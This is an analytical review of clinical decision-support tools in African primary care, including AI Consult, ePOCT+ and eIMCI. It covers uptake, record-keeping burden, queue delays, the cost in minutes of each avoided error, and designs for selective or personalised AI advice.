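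The results also come from an older model, GPT-4o. The 2025 study used a version from August 2024, and the trial used one from May 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2025 that scores on HealthBench, its test of medical answers, had doubled between GPT-4o and its later model o3. A better model should miss fewer problems, which could make the green tick safer to rely on, and it might account for a vomiting patient's need for an injection. But if it takes much longer to answer, it could bring back the waiting that Penda worked to remove.

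Better advice alone may not change how clinicians respond, since the trial's officers seldom fully followed red alerts that reviewers considered sound. Neither study isolated the effect of the interruption, because clinicians with the tool received both the advice and the red box, while the others received neither. Penda could test whether the interruption is worth the time it takes by showing the same serious warnings as a red box to some clinicians and as an optional yellow bell to others.

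## Uptake in public health services

In roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of tracked consultations at government clinics in Tanzania and Rwanda, health workers used a tablet tool that guides them through a sick child's assessment. Most of the South African clinics that received a similar tool on desktop computers hardly used it. Nurses there praised the tool, but it slowed them down and added to their record-keeping. When the queue grew, they went back to the paper guidelines, which some knew by heart.

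### Guided assessment of sick children

In the 1990s the World Health Organization and UNICEF developed the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), a set of guidelines for nurses who treat sick children in primary care. More than 75 countries have adopted it, but health workers often skip parts of the assessment. A guided-assessment tool shows the guidelines on a screen and gives advice only after the health worker has entered the findings.

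Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old with a cough. A nurse working from habit might listen to her, diagnose a chest infection and prescribe an antibiotic within a few minutes. With a guided tool, the nurse enters the complaint, answers questions about fever, convulsions and whether the child can drink, weighs the child and counts breaths. The tool may also call for a blood test. It suggests a diagnosis and a treatment only after these steps.

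Unlike an alert, a guided assessment can lengthen every sick child's visit. It also requires more data entry than AI Consult, which checks notes that clinicians in Penda's private clinics would write anyway. Uptake of guided tools can show whether busy staff will put up with a longer assessment, but not how they would treat advice from an LLM, because the tools follow fixed rules.

ePOCT+, the tool in the Tanzanian and Rwandan trials, covers children up to the age of 14. It comes with devices that measure oxygen and haemoglobin in the blood, and with a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that helps to show whether a child needs an antibiotic. According to *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite*, its developers tried to improve uptake by adding an emergency button and letting health workers refuse any suggested diagnosis or treatment.

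### Use in Tanzania and Rwanda

Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomly assigned 40 government or government-designated facilities in Tanzania to ePOCT+ or usual care. Clinical officers and nurses provide most of the care there. Over 11 months, they used ePOCT+ in 17,985 of 23,593 consultations (76.2%), more than double the average uptake in the trials that Kouri and colleagues pooled. The researchers counted ePOCT+ as used only if the health worker had recorded the final treatment in it.

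The Rwandan trial took place in 32 public health centres, where nurses see the children. Half of the centres started using ePOCT+ at the beginning of the trial, and the other half started after five months of usual care (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*). Use did not decline in the first group, where nurses completed 75% of new consultations in the tool in both the first five months and the next five. In the second group, which had the tool for only five months, nurses completed 64%.

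Some consultations may be missing for reasons that have little to do with the guided questions. Health workers giving usual care also had to fill in a form on the same kind of tablet, recording diagnoses and treatments but receiving no advice. In Rwanda, nurses in the second group completed this plain form in 68% of consultations before they received ePOCT+, only slightly more than the 64% they completed afterwards. The main obstacle there seems to have been entering data on a tablet.

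In Tanzania, by contrast, staff given the plain form completed it in 91.4% of consultations, 15 percentage points more than staff given ePOCT+. That comparison was randomised, so it is better evidence that the longer assessment itself discouraged some staff.

Uptake across all sick children was lower than these percentages suggest, which cover only children enrolled in the trials. The Rwandan team screened 85,212 consultations, of which 10% were ineligible and another 18% were excluded for practical reasons, such as a computer fault or the absence of a trained nurse. About 78% of eligible children enrolled, and nurses used ePOCT+ for 71% of the enrolled children whose clinics had it. If enrolment was similar throughout the trial, the tool reached roughly 55% of eligible children.

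Nurses also had help from registration assistants, whom an ordinary clinic would lack. The study team and health centres jointly hired these assistants, who obtained consent and entered each child's details before the consultation on weekdays. A ministry that introduced the same tool without them would have to give that job to someone else, probably the nurse.

Uptake was lower in the busier of the two groups of Rwandan centres. The less busy group averaged 9.3 outpatient clinicians per centre and typically saw 236 children under five a month, about 25 per clinician. The busier group averaged 7.8 clinicians and typically saw 286 young children, about 37 per clinician. Kulinkina and colleagues say that high patient numbers and staff turnover made it harder to use the tool consistently. This fits the idea that workload discourages added steps, but the researchers did not assign the centres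 at random, and the busier group had completed fewer forms than the other group even before it received the tool.

### Antibiotics and the missing consultations

ePOCT+ was meant to reduce unnecessary antibiotics, and it seems to have done so on a large scale. In consultations that health workers completed on the tablet, they prescribed antibiotics to 23.2% of children with ePOCT+ and 70.1% with usual care in Tanzania. The Rwandan figures were almost the same, at 24.5% and 70.5%.

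These figures leave out every consultation in which the health worker abandoned the tablet. A nurse who had already decided on an antibiotic may have seen little reason to finish the questions, so both teams repeated the analysis on the worst-case assumption that every child with an incomplete record received an antibiotic.

For every 100 children in the first group of Rwandan centres, nurses completed 75 records and prescribed antibiotics in about 18 of those cases. Assuming that the other 25 children all received antibiotics brings the total to 43. The same method gives 80 per 100 for usual care, so the drop is 37 percentage points instead of 46. Kulinkina and colleagues think the true effect is probably closer to the smaller figure. In Tanzania, the same harsh assumption reduced the effect from 46 points to 34. It treats each consultation without the tool as a lost opportunity to avoid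 an antibiotic, so the result depends heavily on uptake.

Prescribing fewer antibiotics did not clearly harm the children. In Tanzania, 3.7% of those in clinics with ePOCT+ had not improved after a week or had gone to hospital unexpectedly, compared with 3.8% in the other clinics. In Rwanda, however, deaths and unplanned hospital stays were rare but more common in the first group of centres with ePOCT+ (0.66%) than in the centres giving usual care (0.36%). Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that the first group's patients were already sicker. When the usual-care centres switched to ePOCT+, their rate rose to 0.58%, an increase that could be due to chance.

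Nurses rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses the tool proposed. They were apparently more willing to follow its advice to treat than its advice to hold back. They rarely refused an antibiotic it recommended, but about a quarter of all the antibiotics they prescribed were ones they had added themselves. How often they added antibiotics varied widely between nurses and between centres, which suggests habit more than unusual patients.

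Health workers can also use a tool for most patients with little effect on prescribing or health outcomes. In *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* (Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues, 2025), health workers at 24 government facilities in Tanzania used a guided tool for an estimated 75% of enrolled children, about the same share as in the ePOCT+ trial. They had also received pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger or toe and measure oxygen in the blood. Antibiotic prescribing did not fall significantly, and the children had no fewer deaths or unplanned hospital stays.

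Clinics with ePOCT+ received C-reactive protein tests as well as guided questions on a screen. Mentors visited or called them and showed them how their antibiotic prescribing compared with that of other clinics. Kulinkina and colleagues suggest that differences in tests and mentoring may explain why a similar tool had a smaller effect in Kenya and Senegal. The ePOCT+ trials cannot show how much of the improvement came from the guided questions, because clinics received the questions, tests and mentoring together.

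### Low use in South Africa

Horwood, Luthuli and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of using e-health technologies to support clinical care in rural Africa*, followed the introduction of eIMCI, an electronic version of IMCI, at 15 clinics in a mostly rural district of KwaZulu-Natal. Each clinic had one nurse trained to use it. The nurse had to answer every question in one part of the assessment before moving to the next.

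The researchers measured uptake by dividing the number of uses the software recorded by the number of visits from children under five. In March 2021, five months after training began, the median clinic used eIMCI for 24% of these visits. By May the median was 6%. Two clinics were still using it for about 60% of visits that month, but nine of the 15 were below 10%, and two of those did not use it at all.

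These figures understate how often trained nurses used eIMCI when they could. The total includes visits to other nurses, as well as routine check-ups, for which eIMCI was optional. Short-staffed clinics also moved trained nurses to rooms without a computer, or to other patients. But a manager who wants to know how many children benefit from a tool needs to count those visits too, because a tool that depends on one nurse goes unused when that nurse is on leave or moves to the chronic disease queue.

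In interviews and group discussions, the nurses described eIMCI as thorough and helpful. Several said it gave them confidence that they had not missed anything. Their reasons for not using it were mostly practical:

- eIMCI logged them out after a short break. A nurse who saw a pregnant woman between two children had to log in again, and sometimes the system refused because it considered the nurse already logged in.
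- Many had little experience with computers, and two of the 15 had never used one. They struggled to follow instructions by telephone, so a minor fault could put eIMCI out of use until a technician came.
- If a grandmother brought the child and did not know the date of birth or vaccination history, the nurse could not enter "unknown". Some nurses guessed or made up an answer to get to the next screen.
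- On paper, a nurse who knew the guidelines could skip parts of them when the clinic was busy. eIMCI did not allow this.

One nurse, who took longer over each child while learning eIMCI, also said that a colleague in the next room slowed down to avoid seeing more than a fair share of the patients. In a clinic with a single queue, an added step also makes work for staff who don't use the tool, and those staff can discourage colleagues who do.

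### Use under observation

Health workers use these tools more when researchers are in the clinic. *Electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)* (Horwood, Haskins and colleagues, 2024) reports the randomised trial that included the South African interviews. Between February and June 2021, evaluators spent up to a week at each clinic and assessed 152 children in all, each just after one of the trained nurses had seen them. The nurses had used eIMCI for all 152, although logs from the same months show that most clinics seldom used it.

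Burkina Faso had a smaller gap. Its health ministry and the Swiss charity Terre des hommes introduced the REC (French initials for "electronic consultation register"), a tablet tool for consultations with children under five. In *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI* (Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), health workers in districts with the tool used it in 97% of observed consultations, but researchers had told each clinic the day before that they were coming. *Predicting malaria epidemics in Burkina Faso with machine learning*, which uses the tablets' data, puts routine use at 92% of children's consultations in participating clinics. By then the programme covered more than two-thirds of the country and recorded about 200,000 consultations a month.

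| Country | Routine use | Use with researchers present |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 6% (median clinic, May 2021) | 100% |
| Tanzania (ePOCT+) | 76% | 95% |
| Burkina Faso | 92% | 97% |

The two South African figures are not directly comparable, because the evaluators looked only at the trained nurse's patients. The Tanzanian comparison is fairer, although observers visited only nine of the 20 clinics with ePOCT+ and watched only consultations with children aged two months to five years. High use under observation shows that staff know how to use the tool and can fit it into a consultation, but it is a poor guide to how much they use it when no one is observing them.

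### Completing the screens without examining the child

Even a completed record doesn't prove that a health worker did the checks. The Tanzanian observations come from *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, a smaller study within the ePOCT+ trial. A clinical officer from outside the clinic sat in on 450 consultations, half of them in clinics with the tool, and noted which of the main IMCI symptoms and signs the health worker assessed.

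| Check | Usual care | ePOCT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of main symptoms and signs assessed | 26.3% | 46.4% |
| Asked about convulsions | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Asked whether the child could drink or breastfeed | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Weighed the child | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| Counted breaths (children with cough or difficulty breathing) | 8.2% | 28.7% |

Health workers with ePOCT+ did more of the assessment but still left out over half of it, even though they used the tool throughout 95% of these consultations. Some probably entered answers without asking the questions. That can be reasonable when the answer is visible, since an experienced clinician can see at a glance that a child is smiling and playing, and such a child is unlikely to be dangerously ill. But the clinician has to ask to find out whether the child had convulsions the night before.

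The observers also saw more antibiotic prescribing than health workers recorded on the tablets in the same clinics on the same days. With ePOCT+, the observed rate was 37.3% and the recorded rate 30.6%. With usual care, the rates were 76.4% and 67.8%. The two sets of children overlapped only in part, but the pattern suggests that the large trial's prescribing figures are somewhat too low in both groups, with little effect on the difference between them.

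Most of the South African nurses talked to the mother and examined the child first, as they always had, and logged in to eIMCI only afterwards. A nurse who has already settled on a diagnosis by then is using the tool to write up the case, and is more tempted to guess the answer to a question about something they forgot to check. Horwood and colleagues think this habit probably led to errors and shortcuts.

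The compulsory questions in eIMCI seem to have helped only where they appeared for every child. Nurses had to check every child for malnutrition, anaemia, HIV and tuberculosis, and those using eIMCI got all four right for 52% of children, compared with 18% for nurses using paper. eIMCI prompted nurses to ask about a cough or fever only if they had first marked the symptom as present. Nurses using it correctly classified 36% of children with fever, compared with 67% on paper. The longer assessment did not lead to better treatment, and in some respects treatment was worse. Nurses using eIMCI were more likely to give a child unnecessary medicine (32% versus 14%) and less likely to provide all the medicines the child needed (82% versus 92%).

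In Burkina Faso, health workers in districts with the tablet assessed children more thoroughly but did not treat them better. They completed 79% of the recommended checks, compared with 54% in the other districts. For signs of immediate danger, the figures were 95% and 34%. Health workers with the tablet also identified the child's illness correctly somewhat more often. But the share of children who received the right prescription for the illness the health worker had identified was 77% with the tablet and 78% without it. Sarrassat and colleagues point out that health workers without the tablet already managed common illnesses fairly well, which left less to improve.

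An instruction that covers every patient may be easier to follow than a selective one, even when it means more work, because health workers don't have to decide each time whether it applies. Beynon and colleagues told health workers in India to measure oxygen in every sick child, and the workers recorded a measurement for about 94%. In Tanzania, the instruction covered all infants under two months, but older children only if they had breathing trouble or a moderate or severe illness. Health workers there with the guided tool recorded a measurement for 46% of the older children who needed one. The countries differ in many other ways, including how carefully clinics write down results, which could also affect these figures.

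### Minutes, queues and perceptions of time

In the South African trial, the median consultation took 28 minutes with eIMCI and 25 minutes on paper. An extra three minutes is modest for a visit of that length but would be large for a five-minute consultation. The nurses had also had at least four months to practise. In a group discussion, one nurse said doing eIMCI properly could take 30 to 40 minutes.

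Staff impressions of a tool influence whether they open it at all. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision support in general practice, includes a study of a tool for maternal care in Ghana and Tanzania. About a third of health workers in the study said they had no time to use the tool, which they blamed on busy periods with too few staff and on their own limited computer skills. These survey answers don't measure how long the tool took.

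Staff are not always as short of time as they report. In *Can smartphones and tablets improve the management of childhood illness in Tanzania?*, an interview study of an earlier tablet tool, many clinicians said that understaffing and long queues had stopped them from using it long term. But the study also cites an assessment of two Tanzanian regions which concluded that clinicians had ample time and were not overworked. Both accounts could be true, because a clinic with long queues at nine in the morning can be empty by three. If so, a tool that staff must use for every child will fail at the busiest hour, even where staff have time to spare over the whole day.

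### Double record-keeping

Health workers in nearly all of these countries complained about entering the same information more than once. Some Tanzanian staff had to record a consultation in ePOCT+, in the clinic's electronic record and in a paper log. In Rwanda, nurses also kept paper IMCI registers and health insurance forms. *Pregnant women's and health workers' perceptions and experiences* describes the same problem with a Rwandan antenatal care tool, where keeping both paper and digital records added work and took more time. Tanzania has an estimated 160 or more digital health systems, many of which do not share data, so each new tool is likely to add another system in which staff must enter data.

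Official inspections can make this worse. While the South African nurses were learning eIMCI, their clinics were being audited under a national quality scheme called Ideal Clinic. The eIMCI printout did not contain everything the auditors required, so nurses filled in eIMCI on the computer as well as the child's health card and the paper chart. Because skipping the chart could lower the clinic's audit score, nurses had a reason to complete it even if they skipped eIMCI and lost a useful prompt.

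Uptake in Burkina Faso may be high partly because the programme avoids some of this problem. Health workers use its tablet to record consultations as well as to get advice, and it supplies the data that district managers use. The programme also trained all the health workers in a district, whereas the South African one trained a single nurse per clinic. Supervisors visited every month, and teams met several times a year to solve local problems. *Realistic Evaluation of the Integrated Electronic Diagnosis Approach (IeDA)* reports that success also depended heavily on the attitude of clinic managers and on whether staff could talk to them openly. Nobody has tested these features separately, so it is unclear which a ministry with less money could drop.

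Modi makes a similar case about AI in hospitals, arguing that managers should decide which tasks a new tool will replace before they install it. However, saving time on a task does not always make the work feel lighter. Modi cites research on AI tools for documentation and decision support in which clinicians spent less time on each note but reported more mental fatigue because they had to keep monitoring the software. Clinicians may therefore accept note-taking software more readily than a guided assessment, but it also gives them something new to check.

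Kulinkina and colleagues want Rwanda to build ePOCT+ into its national electronic record, so that nurses enter each finding once. This would remove a common reason for not using the tool, but perhaps not all of the resistance. In the Tanzanian trial, staff in both groups had to fill in a tablet on top of their usual records, but the completion rate for consultations was 15 percentage points lower in the group with the guided questions. With a single record, staff would no longer have to enter findings twice, but they would still have to ask the questions, examine the child and wait for the test results while other families queued.

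## The time an added step takes and where it repays it

An extra minute per consultation delays patients far more in a nearly full clinic than in a half-empty one. If four patients arrive an hour, lengthening the average consultation from 13 to 14 minutes can more than double the average wait over time. The step may still be worth the delay if it prevents enough harm, and adding it only where an error is likely reduces the delay.

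### A minute in a quiet clinic and in a full one

The simplest model of a queue has one clinician, patients who arrive at random, and consultations of varying length. If u is the share of the clinician's time that consultations occupy, then:

mean wait = average consultation length × u/(1 − u)

With four patients an hour and 13-minute consultations, the clinician is busy for 52 minutes of every hour and free for eight. The fraction u/(1 − u) is therefore 52/8, or 6.5, and the mean wait is 13 × 6.5, or about 85 minutes. With 14-minute consultations, the clinician is free for only four minutes an hour. The fraction rises to 56/4, or 14, and the mean wait to 14 × 14, or 196 minutes.

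| Patients per hour | Mean wait, 13-minute consultations | Mean wait, 14-minute consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 24 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 4 | 85 minutes | 196 minutes |

The clinician needs the free minutes to catch up after a long consultation or a cluster of arrivals. In the busiest clinic, the extra minute per patient halves that free time. At 15 minutes per consultation, none is left, and the queue grows for as long as the clinic stays open. The 3.42 minutes that AI Consult added in the 2025 study would push this clinic's consultations past 15 minutes.

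The formula assumes that patients arrive at a steady average rate, wait their turn and never give up. It also assumes that most consultations are fairly short and a few are very long. If all consultations took the same time, the waits would be half as long, and appointments would shorten them further by spreading out arrivals. Clinicians may also speed up when the waiting room fills, and may skip the added step when they do.

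The long-run figures also overstate the delay in a single session. A wait of 196 minutes would take days of non-stop opening to develop, but most clinics close at night. In a four-hour session with 16 patients, an extra minute per patient delays the last patient by at most 15 minutes, one for each patient seen earlier. The delay is shorter if the clinician has a gap during the session. In many public clinics, a crowd is already waiting when the doors open, so the clinician may have no gap and finish 16 minutes later.

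### Minutes per error avoided

To compare steps, a clinic can calculate the minutes each one takes to prevent an error:

minutes per error avoided = extra time per visit × visits needed to avoid one error

Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. At 3.42 extra minutes per visit, that is about 48 minutes per treatment error avoided, or nearly four ordinary consultations at Penda. The same calculation for other kinds of error gives the following results.

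| Kind of error | Visits per error avoided | Minutes per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 11.3 | 39 |
| Treatment | 13.9 | 48 |
| Diagnosis | 18.1 | 62 |
| Choice of tests | 27.8 | 95 |

Each row counts the full 3.42 minutes against one kind of error, although the tool reduced all four kinds in that time. Across all four, it prevented about one error in every four visits, or one for every 14 minutes added. That figure overstates the benefit, because one lapse can be counted as several errors. A clinician who doesn't ask about a symptom may order the wrong test and then make the wrong diagnosis.

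The calculation also uses the difference between two medians in place of the mean extra time. If the tool made a few visits much longer, the mean increase was larger and preventing each error took more time than calculated. The number of visits needed to prevent one error is also uncertain, and the confidence interval for the reduction in treatment errors implies anything from about 33 to 89 minutes per error. In the later trial, consultations were at most about a minute longer with the tool. If that minute had prevented as many errors, each would have taken no more than 14 minutes to prevent, but the trial did not measure errors in the same way.

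Fewer errors in the notes may not mean fewer errors in care. In the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, academic physicians who read the notes preferred the plans that health workers had revised after LLM feedback. But physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. If only half of the apparent reduction in treatment errors at Penda was real, each error took about 95 minutes to prevent.

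### A rule for showing a step

Whether 48 minutes is a good price depends on how harmful the error is and how many people are waiting. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong and L the harm that a wrong decision does. Without an added step, the expected harm is p × L. If the step corrects a share r of the errors, it prevents p × r × L of that harm. If it takes t minutes and each minute costs c, its cost is t × c. The step is therefore worth showing when:

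p × r × L > t × c

The harm from an error and the time an added step takes can be compared in a common unit, such as minutes of waiting. c can then be the number of people each added minute delays, and L the total minutes of waiting a clinic would accept to prevent one error. If the waiting room is empty, a minute delays only the patient in the consulting room, so c is 1. With ten people waiting, c is 11, or higher if more arrive before the clinician catches up.

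Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin while ten other people wait. Of such orders, 30% are mistakes, and in the rest the doctor knows about the warfarin and has planned for it. A half-minute warning corrects 40% of the mistakes, and the clinic would accept 600 minutes of waiting to prevent one. The warning is therefore worth an average of 72 minutes of waiting per order (0.3 × 0.4 × 600). It delays the patient and the ten others by half a minute each, or 5.5 minutes in total, so the benefit easily exceeds the delay.

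Now suppose the software makes the doctor choose a painkiller before it shows any advice, which adds a minute for every patient in pain. Only 5% of these choices are wrong, the step corrects 20% of them, and the average error is less serious, equivalent to 200 minutes. The benefit per patient is 0.05 × 0.2 × 200, or 2 minutes. That is more than the 1 minute the step takes in an empty clinic, but less than the 11 minutes it takes in total when ten people are waiting.

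A busy clinic may still have reason to keep its checks, because hurried clinicians may make more mistakes. In this example, though, with ten people waiting, the error rate would have to rise from 5% to more than 27.5% for the step to save more time than it takes. Hurry can also make the check less effective, as it seemed to when medical students searched for answers under time pressure.

Rearranged, the rule requires L/c to exceed t/(p × r), the number of minutes per error avoided. For AI Consult that number is 48, so a clinic with nobody waiting would have to accept 48 minutes of delay to prevent one treatment error. If ten people were always waiting, it would have to accept a total of nearly nine hours across everyone delayed.

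The share r must be net of the correct decisions that a step leads clinicians to abandon. In Nigeria, r was probably close to zero. The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move testing and prescribing away from the physician's choices as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They changed their prescribing for 54% of patients, so the feedback took effort without much apparent benefit.

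In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner (2013) uses probability theory to argue that people who cannot tell good advice from bad do better to accept it routinely or ignore it routinely than to weigh it each time. A clinic cannot safely let its staff accept all advice, but it can avoid asking them to judge advice they cannot check.

### Ways of choosing the cases

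A tool that interrupts only some decisions has to estimate which ones are worth the time. According to *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), the best policy is to advise on every case if considering advice takes no time or effort and people always recognise advice that would improve their decision. In a crowded clinic, considering advice does take time and effort, and clinicians don't always recognise useful advice.

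| Basis for showing the step | Main attraction | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the suspected problem | Saves interruptions for the most harmful errors | Problems the software rates as minor or does not detect |
| Uncertainty of the AI model | Needs nothing from the clinician | Confident mistakes by the AI |
| Disagreement with the clinician's first answer | Interrupts only when there is a conflict to resolve | Mistakes the clinician and the AI share |
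| The individual clinician's habits | Spares clinicians who already check well | Lapses by clinicians the software considers careful |

Severity tiers, such as AI Consult's red, yellow and green, are the easiest of these to introduce, and they seem to direct clinicians' effort reasonably well. In visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, clinicians with the tool made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians without it, compared with 16.0% fewer across all visits. For treatment errors, the reductions were 18.0% and 12.7%. However, clinicians with the tool had begun to avoid triggering some red alerts, so the remaining red-alert visits may not have been comparable between the two groups.

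Disagreement between the clinician and the software is a good point to add a step, because advice that matches the clinician's decision can't change it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) builds on this idea by weighing the expected gain from advice against the time people spend resolving a contradiction. Under this approach, software should withhold advice when the expected gain doesn't justify the time. The clinician has to record a decision first so that the software can detect a disagreement.

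In a large experiment, Noti and Chen (2022, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*) found that people made better decisions when an algorithm advised them only when it was likely to help than when it always advised them. Giving advice selectively can therefore improve decisions as well as save time, provided the software picks the right moments.

### Errors that the selector misses

A tool that adds a checking step only to advice it rates as doubtful does not help clinicians catch wrong advice it rates as sound. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and clinicians working alone would have decided those 100 cases correctly. Without an added step, they follow 35 of the wrong recommendations.

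The clinic adds a step that appears for 60 of the wrong recommendations and 90 of the right ones, interrupting only 15% of decisions. Where it appears, clinicians follow 15% of the wrong recommendations instead of 35%, which cuts errors from 21 to nine. They still follow 35% of the 40 wrong recommendations that the selector missed, making another 14 errors. The total falls from 35 to 23. Even if the step prevented every error where it appeared, 14 would remain.

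The result is worse if clinicians assume that advice is safe when the step does not appear. If they follow 50% of the missed errors, the total is 29. At 65% it is back to 35, and the clinic has interrupted 150 decisions without reducing the total. The treatment errors that AI Consult marked with green ticks show that such misses can be common.

A clinic can estimate how many serious errors the software misses by taking a small random sample of the decisions it doesn't flag and either showing the added step or sending the case to a reviewer. If reviewers find a serious error in four of 200 such cases, the clinic has a rough miss rate of 2%. Without such a sample, the software's records cover only the possible errors it flags.

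### Withholding doubtful advice

Another use of selection is selective prediction, which hides the AI's advice when it is likely to be wrong. This takes no extra clicks, and in theory clinicians decide as well when the advice is hidden as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

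The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, or severe trouble breathing, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient could have any combination of the three. Clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction. In the other group, the software replaced doubtful predictions with a message that it "defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was doubtful.

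| | No AI | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments but not the omissions, which were as common as when clinicians saw wrong advice. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction for heart failure to mean that the patient didn't have it, or concentrated on the conditions that did have predictions. They had all ticked a box confirming that they understood the message. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the omissions, but unneeded treatments did not increase in the same way.

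Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in their practice and by two points among those who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what a withheld prediction means. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

The experiment was a best case for selective prediction. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one and a few right ones. Software in a clinic wouldn't have those diagnoses, so some wrong predictions would stay on the screen, and clinicians would presumably follow them as often as before.

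In a busy clinic, an omission may be the more dangerous error because a patient with untreated pneumonia can get worse at home. A safer design might hide all three predictions if one is doubtful, or show a short prompt to consider each condition, but the experiment tested neither.

### Adapting to the individual clinician

Clinicians differ in how readily they follow advice, and the same clinician's trust can change during a shift. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) studied these changes in trust among doctors who diagnosed 30 written cases with a simulated AI. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

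The researchers then changed what the AI displayed according to the latest trust rating. A doctor whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why the diagnosis might be wrong, and one whose trust was below 5 saw reasons in its favour. Both kinds of reasons worked better when shown only at those moments than when shown every time. This supports the idea that people pay less attention to a step once it becomes routine, although each version of the medical experiment had only 20 doctors.

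Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a ten-second pause after the advice appeared, used only when trust was high. The pause reduced overreliance, but the participants were members of the public answering school science questions. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown for ten seconds when trust was low, did not help.

A clinic would struggle to copy this design because it depends on knowing how much a doctor trusts the software at each moment. Asking for a trust rating after every patient would add another step. The researchers tried to infer trust from earlier decisions instead, but their best method's estimates correlated only moderately with the trust people reported (0.51). The method also used information that a clinic rarely has, since a doctor may never learn whether a patient's diagnosis was right.

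Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, used a quicker measure of overreliance. Members of the public had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many imaginary aliens as possible by solving logic puzzles. The researchers included "probe" questions with deliberately wrong AI advice. Two probes were enough to predict, with over 90% accuracy, whether a person would be in the more or less overreliant half of participants.

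The software then chose whether each person saw advice before deciding, after deciding or not at all. For example, overreliant people saw no recommendation when the AI was uncertain. They were more accurate than with fixed designs, while the others did about equally well with any design. On average, personalised help was at least as fast as the alternatives. That is useful because the team's earlier experiment, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), found that hurried people answered fastest when advice came first but also overrelied on it more.

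A clinic could not ethically show clinicians deliberately wrong advice about a real patient, so it would have to use such probes in training cases. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that overreliance varies with the task and the day, so one training session might not predict how a clinician behaves at the end of a long shift. Staff could also resent being labelled overreliant, particularly if managers saw the label.

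Other systems learn from experience which kind of help suits each user. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Modiste, which was tested on image and language tasks. In 2026 Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, described a similar system by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. It chooses between a full recommendation, a partial explanation and no answer, based on the user's skill and need for cognition and the AI's confidence. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, who selected exercise for fictitious patients, those using the system made more accurate decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation.

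Such a system needs data on many of someone's decisions, and on which were right, before it can adapt to them. It is therefore least suited to clinics where staff change often and outcomes go unrecorded. None of these experiments adapted the help to how many patients were waiting, although a clinic's software could often count them more easily than it could estimate a clinician's trust.

### Making the check quicker

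Clinics can also keep a check but make it faster. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. If a doctor has to reread the whole record to verify a recommendation, deciding without the AI may be just as quick, and accepting the advice unchecked is quicker than either.

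For the patient on warfarin, the warning could show the line of the hospital letter that mentions the drug, with its date and the latest clotting test result. The doctor could then confirm the danger in ten seconds instead of spending a minute looking for the letter. With the values used earlier for the warfarin warning and ten people waiting, a one-minute check is worth the time only if at least 4.6% of such orders are mistakes. For a ten-second check, the threshold falls to 0.8%.

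The display has to contain the patient's data, not just an argument for the advice, because even a citation can mislead, as it seemed to with CORA. A single line from the letter could also mislead if the next line says the hospital stopped the warfarin. A link that opens the letter at the right place would let a doctor who has doubts read on, without adding time for the others.

Making AI recommendations easier to check may also work where forcing people to think does not, because a delay gives people time but no new information. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three steps meant to force participants to think failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking.

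### Another time or another colleague

Some checks could move out of the consultation to a time when an added minute matters less because nobody is waiting. Software could review the drug lists of patients with appointments the night before and leave a short note for the doctor. This is harder in a walk-in clinic, but the software could run the same review when a patient registers. The doctor would then know that a patient takes warfarin when choosing a painkiller, and would have no decision to reverse.

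Checks after the visit suit errors that do harm slowly. If a doctor starts a patient on a blood pressure drug at an unsuitable dose, a colleague can review the prescription that afternoon and phone the patient. A later check does not help a child who needs oxygen immediately, or a patient without a phone.

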